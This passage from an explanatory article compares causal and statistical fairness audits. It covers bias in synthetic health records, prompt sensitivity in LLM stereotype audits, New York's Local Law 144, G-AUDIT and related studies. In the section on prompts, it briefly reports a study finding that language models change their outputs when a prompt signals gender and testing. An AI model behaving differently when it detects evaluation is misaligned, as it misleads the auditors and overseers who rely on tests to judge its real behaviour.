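| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | −4.8 ± 0.3 | 4.7 ± 0.7 | −1.2 ± 5.6 | −1.2 ± 5.4 |
| Synthetic records | −4.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.7 | −0.6 ± 5.8 | −4.9 ± 5.7 |

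In the figures Nagesh and colleagues report, the direct effect in the synthetic data differs from that in the real data by about 10 percent, but the indirect effect has vanished. In the real data, the indirect effect almost exactly offset the direct effect, so the average raw gap is four times as large in the synthetic data. These figures contradict the researchers' statement that the raw gap, the direct effect and the indirect effect all deviate by less than 10 percent.

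Even that comparison is uncertain because the spurious effect varied so much. Its standard deviation was between 4.8 and 6.4 points across the real and synthetic records and the predictions from models trained on them, while its average was never more than 3.6 points from zero. The study therefore cannot establish the direction of the spurious effect, which makes the raw gap uncertain too.

The paper also reports that training a causally fair model on synthetic data reduced bias by 70 percent. The direct effect shrank from 0.7 to 0.2 points, a difference equivalent to one or two of the 299 patients. The graph also wrongly treats the length of follow-up as a mediator. A patient's death ends the follow-up, so its length is partly a consequence of the outcome.

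Real records in the prompt can also introduce bias. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025), researchers deliberately biased the example records, and the bias spread to the synthetic tables and to classifiers trained on them. Much of the data's remaining structure stayed intact, so a general check of data quality could easily miss the bias.

### Prompts, reference populations and training text

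Changing the prompt can change the result of an audit. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested eight language models on 200 stereotype statements. In 17.1 percent of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed across five equivalent wordings of the question. Some of this variation was random, since repeating an identical prompt three times changed the answer in 6.3 percent of combinations, compared with 10.5 percent for three different wordings. The bias ranking also depended on the type of task, with 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapping places across four task formats.

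Spreading the questions over many prompt templates reduces error. With 200 responses per model, Gan and colleagues found an average error of 10.6 points when all the responses came from one template and 1.9 points when they came from a random mix of templates. Plečko's confidence intervals do not include this source of error, because the study used one basic story prompt.

Models may also respond to signs that they are being tested. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender and to testing. A prompt that lists race next to marijuana use might have a similar effect. If so, the stories would understate the bias in ordinary use.

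An audit's result depends as much on the reference population as on the prompt. Plečko compared the models with US surveys from 2023. A model could match those surveys and still be badly wrong about another country. Surveys can also contain label bias, for example if one group has less access to doctors and more of its diabetes goes undiagnosed.

None of these audits identifies the documents from which a model learned its mechanisms, and such a search often fails even when the training data are public. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler kind of bias, the habit of giving the same answer when many would do, such as "Monarch" when asked for a random butterfly. They searched an open model's fine-tuning data for the sources of 1,590 such habits, but could trace only a small fraction to a particular example. They think that most came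 from patterns spread across many examples. Among the habits that almost always survived rewording, the model had the same favourite answer before fine-tuning in 62 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent among those that depended most on wording. An auditor who finds a stereotype in a model's stories may therefore have no particular document to correct.

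## What causal audits and statistical audits can each show

Most fairness audits in practice do not use a causal graph. They are statistical audits, which compare rates, errors or associations across groups. A statistical audit needs less data and fewer assumptions than a causal one, but it also answers fewer questions:

| | Statistical audit | Causal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a gap? | Measures it directly | Measures it, and can find effects that cancel out |
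| Where does it come from? | Lists variables that go along with the gap | Divides the gap among paths, if the graph is right |
| Who is affected? | Compares any recorded subgroup that is large enough | Also estimates how a subgroup would have fared under different treatment |
| What should change? | Shows whether rates moved after a repair | Predicts which repairs would work |
| Can an outsider check the answer? | Yes, from a table of counts | Only with the full records and the reasons for each arrow |
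| Data needed | Decisions and group membership, plus true outcomes for error rates | The same, plus confounders and mediators |
| Expertise needed | Basic statistics | Causal inference, and people who know how the records arose |
| Main assumptions | The records cover the right people, and the outcome means what it seems to | The same, plus every arrow and hidden cause left out of the graph |

For example, a statistical audit would give the same result for the two stylised universities with a 14-point gap, but a causal audit could distinguish them. However, a causal audit could not determine which of the two causal models is right in the later promotion example, because both produce identical records.

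### Selection rates and New York's hiring law

The simplest statistical audit of hiring divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Berkeley as a whole would have failed this test, with a ratio of 0.78 for women.

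The four-fifths rule is a rough screen. A tool that accepts 98 percent of one group and 80 percent of another passes with a ratio of 0.82, although it rejects the second group at ten times the rate of the first. The ratio also ignores sample size. An employer that hires four of ten men and three of ten women fails with a ratio of 0.75, but hiring one more of those women would make the two rates equal.

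New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires such ratios for software that screens candidates for jobs or promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a very low ratio can still comply.

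DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the categories that employers report to the EEOC. Auditors must also cover combinations such as Black women, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. For tools that give scores, the scoring rate replaces the selection rate. Auditors may leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, such as 150 people in a file of 10,000 applicants. According to CIO Dive, the summary must justify the omission and give the group's size and rate.

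The rule also lets auditors combine records from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a gap between men and women. Suppose one employer selects 60 percent of 100 men and 45 percent of 400 women, and another selects 20 percent of 400 men and 15 percent of 100 women. At both employers, the women's selection rate is 0.75 times the men's. In the combined records, the tool selects 28 percent of men and 39 percent of women, so women seem to be favored. This is Simpson's paradox again, with employers in place of departments. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records to such an audit, but the combined results can still hide the gap.

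Outsiders can easily check a published ratio, but they first have to know that the employer uses a tool. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where DCWP had found one. DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that DCWP did not adequately review the bias audits either, and that it has agreed to most of the recommendations.

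Local Law 144 requires audits to report rates but not their causes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, but it does not prescribe causal analysis either. Binkyte and colleagues discuss a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have let victims demand evidence of compliance with the Act's technical standards, but not the code or other material that a causal analysis might need. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Lawsuits can still depend on a causal question, such as whether an applicant would have got the job if not for her sex. A company may therefore meet every audit requirement and still have no evidence on that question.

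### Why equal performance can be a poor sign of fairness

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups if the groups themselves differ. Yet many audits of medical and other predictive models compare error rates or accuracy by subgroup and treat a difference as a fairness problem.

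Suppose a test sorts patients correctly into those with an 80 percent chance of a disease and those with a 20 percent chance. A clinic flags everyone in the high-risk category. The test means the same thing in both groups, but group A has more high-risk members:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members at high risk | 50% | 20% |
| Sick people the clinic flags | 80% | 50% |
| Healthy people the clinic flags | 20% | 6% |

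The clinic misses half of the sick people in group B, although it treats everyone with the same risk alike. Equal detection would require flagging 80 percent of them, and to do that the clinic would also have to flag 60 percent of group B's low-risk members. The share of healthy people flagged in that group would then rise from 6 to 62 percent. The missed cases still harm group B, but a better test would help more than a different threshold.

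Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation to test whether such a difference explains a gap. The auditor reweights the whole population to match the subgroup's mix of some variable, then compares the model's performance on the two. In the example, reweighting everyone to group B's mix of risks gives a detection rate of 50 percent, the same as group B's own rate, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap.

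The right variable to control for depends on the causal graph. For a model that does not use group membership, the main cases are:

| How the groups differ | What explains the gap in performance |
|---|---|
| They have different features, but the same features imply the same risk | The features |
| The outcome is more common in one group, but it produces the same features in both | The outcome |
| The same features imply different risks for another reason | Neither one alone |

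In the last case, adding group membership as a feature should improve the predictions. If the new model is as good as possible, the distribution of its risk scores explains the remaining gap. In these graphs, Pfohl and colleagues use two-headed arrows for unrecorded factors that differ between groups, rather than treating the group as a cause. This avoids the dispute over whether race can be a cause.

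The way records are selected can make every comparison misleading. Suppose 20 percent of both groups are ill, and a hospital's records include all the ill people, half of the healthy people in group A and a quarter of those in group B. The disease then appears in 33 percent of group A's records and 50 percent of group B's. A model that learned these rates would look perfectly calibrated on the records but overstate the risk in both groups, more so in group B. Pfohl and colleagues show that when selection depends on the outcome together with group membership or the features, passing a calibration test on the records does not guarantee calibration in the wider population. If selection depends only on the features or the group, the best model that uses both remains valid.

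The researchers also tried controlled evaluation on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups on two tasks. In predicting who has public health insurance, group membership improved the predictions for nearly every group, and the features did not generally explain the gaps in performance. In predicting who earns more than $50,000, group membership helped less and the features explained more. They did not know the true causal graph for either task, so they could use the tests to rule out some explanations but not to identify the right one.

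Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting controlled evaluations alongside the ordinary subgroup results, with control variables that reflect what experts know about the causes. But a controlled evaluation can hide a model's flaws. A model may predict poorly for people with certain features because the training data include few such people. If most of them are in one group, controlling for those features makes the performance gap between groups disappear. The method also assumes that predicting the recorded outcome accurately for every group is a fair goal, which is not true when the labels are biased.

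### Two audits of health data

An auditor can also screen a dataset before anyone trains a model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed. The journal npj Digital Medicine has since published the study, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). G-AUDIT looks for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in one dataset but have no medical meaning. It gives each recorded attribute two scores:

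- Utility measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. A score of 1 would mean that the attribute determines the label.
- Detectability measures how well a model can work out the attribute from the image, text or table.

An attribute with high scores on both is a likely shortcut. In 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignancy as the label, the scores were:

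| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The model could recover an image's original height even though the researchers had resized every image. Height probably indicates which camera or clinic the image came from. ICT&health describes two clinics in such a dataset, one for patients at high risk of skin cancer and one for general dermatology. The clinics used different cameras, and one of them often placed a ruler beside the lesion, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer.

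An audit limited to protected attributes would have missed these shortcuts. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour did not help to predict malignancy in this dataset. A model could still make more mistakes on dark skin, for instance if it was trained on few examples of it.

To estimate how much damage a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial marker that any model could detect and varied its utility. They then tested the models on images where the marker pointed to the wrong label. When the marker's utility matched that of the real attributes, ranking accuracy (AUC) fell by about 0.2. Real shortcuts are harder to detect and seldom reverse completely, so this is a rough worst case.

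The researchers also audited 5,201 passages from medical notes that might contain stigmatising language. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex did. But specialty was itself related to sex and race, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95 percent of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that used specialty as a shortcut could therefore still treat groups differently, and an auditor would need a causal graph to separate the influences of specialty, race and sex.

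In 34,386 intensive-care records, the most detectable attributes included missing temperature readings and ventilator use. A doctor might accept ventilator use as a sign of serious illness but reject a missing reading as an accident of record-keeping. G-AUDIT cannot make that distinction, and Drenkow and colleagues leave it to experts.

G-AUDIT also needs some causal knowledge for its calculations. If the disease causes the features, the auditor measures detectability among records with the same label, so signs of the disease do not count as signs of the attribute. If the features cause the label, the label may be a collider, and holding it fixed could create a false association. In the medical notes, where the causal direction was unclear, holding the label fixed made little difference.

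Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, went on from detection to repair. Their workflow in the journal JMIR AI has stages for unrepresentative data, proxies, faulty or missing records, and changes over time. They tested part of it on 101,766 hospital visits by people with diabetes, predicting who would return within 30 days. The baseline was an ordinary random forest. The repaired model also used information about missing values and gave more weight to under-represented racial groups. Neither model used race as a feature. The researchers then repeated the comparison on synthetic Medicare claims:

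| | Baseline | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: ranking accuracy | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| Diabetes: gap in positive predictions | 20.6 points | 12.4 points |
| Diabetes: equalised-odds ratio | 0.444 | 0.291 |
| Medicare: gap in positive predictions | 69.3 points | 73.0 points |
| Medicare: equalised-odds ratio | 0.656 | 0.625 |

The equalised-odds ratio here is the lowest detection rate in any racial group divided by the highest, so 1 would be ideal. On the diabetes data, the repair narrowed the gap in predictions but made detection less equal. Both changes are uncertain. For instance, the 95 percent interval for the ratio was 0.222 to 0.685 before the repair and 0.097 to 0.545 after it.

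The workflow cannot determine which of the two metrics matters more, because that depends on why the groups differ. Reweighting suits a dataset in which some groups are too rare, but the audit did not establish that this was the problem. The researchers skipped the proxy stage because they lacked final thresholds, and the stage for changes over time because the data had no dates. They also changed the weights and the missing-data features together, so the results do not show which change had the effect.

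This study also gives a good reason to let outsiders check an audit. An earlier version of the manuscript reported that accuracy and fairness both improved. The researchers withdrew that claim after they rebuilt the analysis from the raw data and could not reproduce the result.

### Whether every metric rests on causal assumptions

Jones and Glocker go further than Pfohl and colleagues. In their "no fair lunch" argument, every metric for measuring bias and every method for reducing it depends on causal assumptions, including ethical ones about which paths to keep. The name alludes to the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no model can be perfect in every setting. The argument has three steps:

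1. A fair model is the one that would predict best in a world without the unfair paths.
2. Any dataset fits opposing causal models, which can have different unfair paths.
3. A metric or repair that is right under one of these models can therefore be wrong under another, and the data do not show which applies.

With the earlier police records, for example, demographic parity is a sensible test if the two groups offend equally and the police miss more offenders in group B. But if the police catch the same share of offenders in both groups, the test is misleading, because equal average scores would overstate group B's risk.

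Some audits can establish a gap between groups without a causal graph. When an employer's software screens applicants, its log can cover every applicant, and the outcome is the software's decision. An auditor can then count, for example, that it passed 40 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. A disparate-impact claim can begin with those numbers, and a city can reasonably require employers to publish them. Someone who values equal rates for their own sake doesn't need a theory of the cause either, although Jones and Glocker could answer that this treats every causal path as unfair.

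The reply applies to little beyond such counts. The gap in the police records shows a gap in offending only under an assumption about the police. Error rates require the same kind of assumption, because they compare predictions with recorded outcomes. The choice of repair also depends on the cause of the gap, as the promotion example showed. The no-fair-lunch argument is therefore too broad if it covers simple counts, but it holds when an auditor calls a gap unfair or decides how to remove it.

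*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a tool that seems to detect biased labels without a causal graph but also needs a causal assumption. It estimates how many examples a model would need to learn the patterns in each group's data. The researchers applied it to 1,024 patients, using three possible definitions of high medical need. The estimates for Black and White high-need patients differed by about 40 percent when need was defined by high total costs, but the difference was not statistically significant when need was defined by the number of active chronic conditions. The results therefore support using chronic conditions as the label, which agrees with other evidence that costs understate Black patients' needs.

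The method assumes that people with the same true condition look alike in every group. This assumption is false where there are presentation disparities, such as the one between men and women with breast cancer, so the test could reject a correct diagnosis as a biased label.

### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness, a causal criterion, is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, a statistical one. If the two always gave the same answer, auditors would not need to draw a causal graph to test for counterfactual fairness.

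They first prove that a counterfactually fair model gives every group the same distribution of predictions. The proof assumes that the model predicts from unobserved factors that are independent of the protected attribute, such as a student's underlying knowledge. Silva accepts this result for the simplest causal graphs, and Bhadane and colleagues prove it for a graph of Berkeley admissions with no hidden common causes. Under that graph, the difference in overall admission rates is enough to show that Berkeley violated the original form of counterfactual fairness, even if applicants' choice of department explained the whole gap.

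The result may not hold when there is a confounder. In the loan file, the counterfactually fair model that uses only age predicts approval for 49.6 percent of men and 45.4 percent of women, because the men are older on average.

The second theorem, which goes from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness, is more controversial. Rosenblatt and Witter take any model that satisfies demographic parity and treat its prediction as the unobserved factor. This factor is independent of the protected attribute because its distribution is the same in every group. A new model that outputs the factor is then counterfactually fair. Silva objects that calling the prediction an unobserved factor does not make it a cause.

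Suppose half of the men and half of the women get a high test score, and a college admits everyone who does. The admission rates are equal. If each applicant would have had the same score had they been the other sex, the college's rule is counterfactually fair. The records would be identical if every high scorer would instead have had a low score and every low scorer a high one, but the rule would then violate counterfactual fairness for every applicant.

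Silva constructs a more general version with bell-shaped scores. The model measures each person against the average and spread of their own group, which guarantees demographic parity. Its counterfactual fairness depends on the correlation between a person's actual score and the score they would have had in the other group, which even an experiment could not reveal. Silva argues that equal rates imply counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

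The two sides partly answer different questions. Rosenblatt and Witter let the analyst build a causal model to suit the predictor, and they acknowledge an earlier proof that equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed in advance. Their theorem still shows that a developer who is free to choose untestable equations can declare any predictor with equal rates counterfactually fair. An auditor should therefore ask for the equations, and the reasons for them, before seeing the predictions.

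Rosenblatt and Witter also report that, on law school data, two simple methods did better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. One simple method rescales each group's predictions to the same average and spread, which keeps the order of people within each group. The comparison is not entirely fair to the original method, because Rosenblatt and Witter used every feature except race and sex for its first level, whereas Kusner and colleagues allow only features that race and sex do not influence. Silva calls the two approaches "diametrically opposite".

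### An order of work that uses both

A statistical audit is cheap enough to run on every system, while a causal audit is most useful when different causes would call for different repairs. An auditor can combine them as follows:

1. **Check the records.** Find out who is missing and whether the outcome means the same thing for every group. No later step can make up for a mistake here.
2. **Compare the groups.** Report counts, selection rates and margins of error for each group and for combinations of groups, separately for each employer or site. Add error rates if the recorded outcomes are trustworthy.
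3. **Screen the variables.** Use a tool such as G-AUDIT to find shortcuts, and controlled evaluations to see whether differences between the groups explain a gap in performance.
4. **Ask whether the cause affects the remedy.** If a model relies on rulers in photographs, the developer can crop them out without a full causal graph. If a gap could come from biased labels, missing people or direct discrimination, the auditor needs a graph to choose between new labels, new records and a new decision rule.
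5. **Test the repair on new cases.** Repeat the comparison of groups on people the repaired system has not seen, using more than one metric.

A small gap at the second step should not always end the audit, because larger effects may offset one another, as they did in the Australian intensive-care data. For decisions with serious consequences, a causal analysis may be worthwhile even when the rates look equal.

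The auditor can also test the audit itself. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* points out that the true amount of bias in real clinical data is unknown, so nobody can confirm that an audit found all of it. The study instead used synthetic data with a known bias. An auditor could similarly change some labels for one group in a copy of the real data and check whether the audit detects the change.

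Sometimes the causal analysis leaves two plausible graphs that imply different repairs. An organisation that controls the decision can then try a repair on a small scale, as with the lottery for course places in the promotion example.
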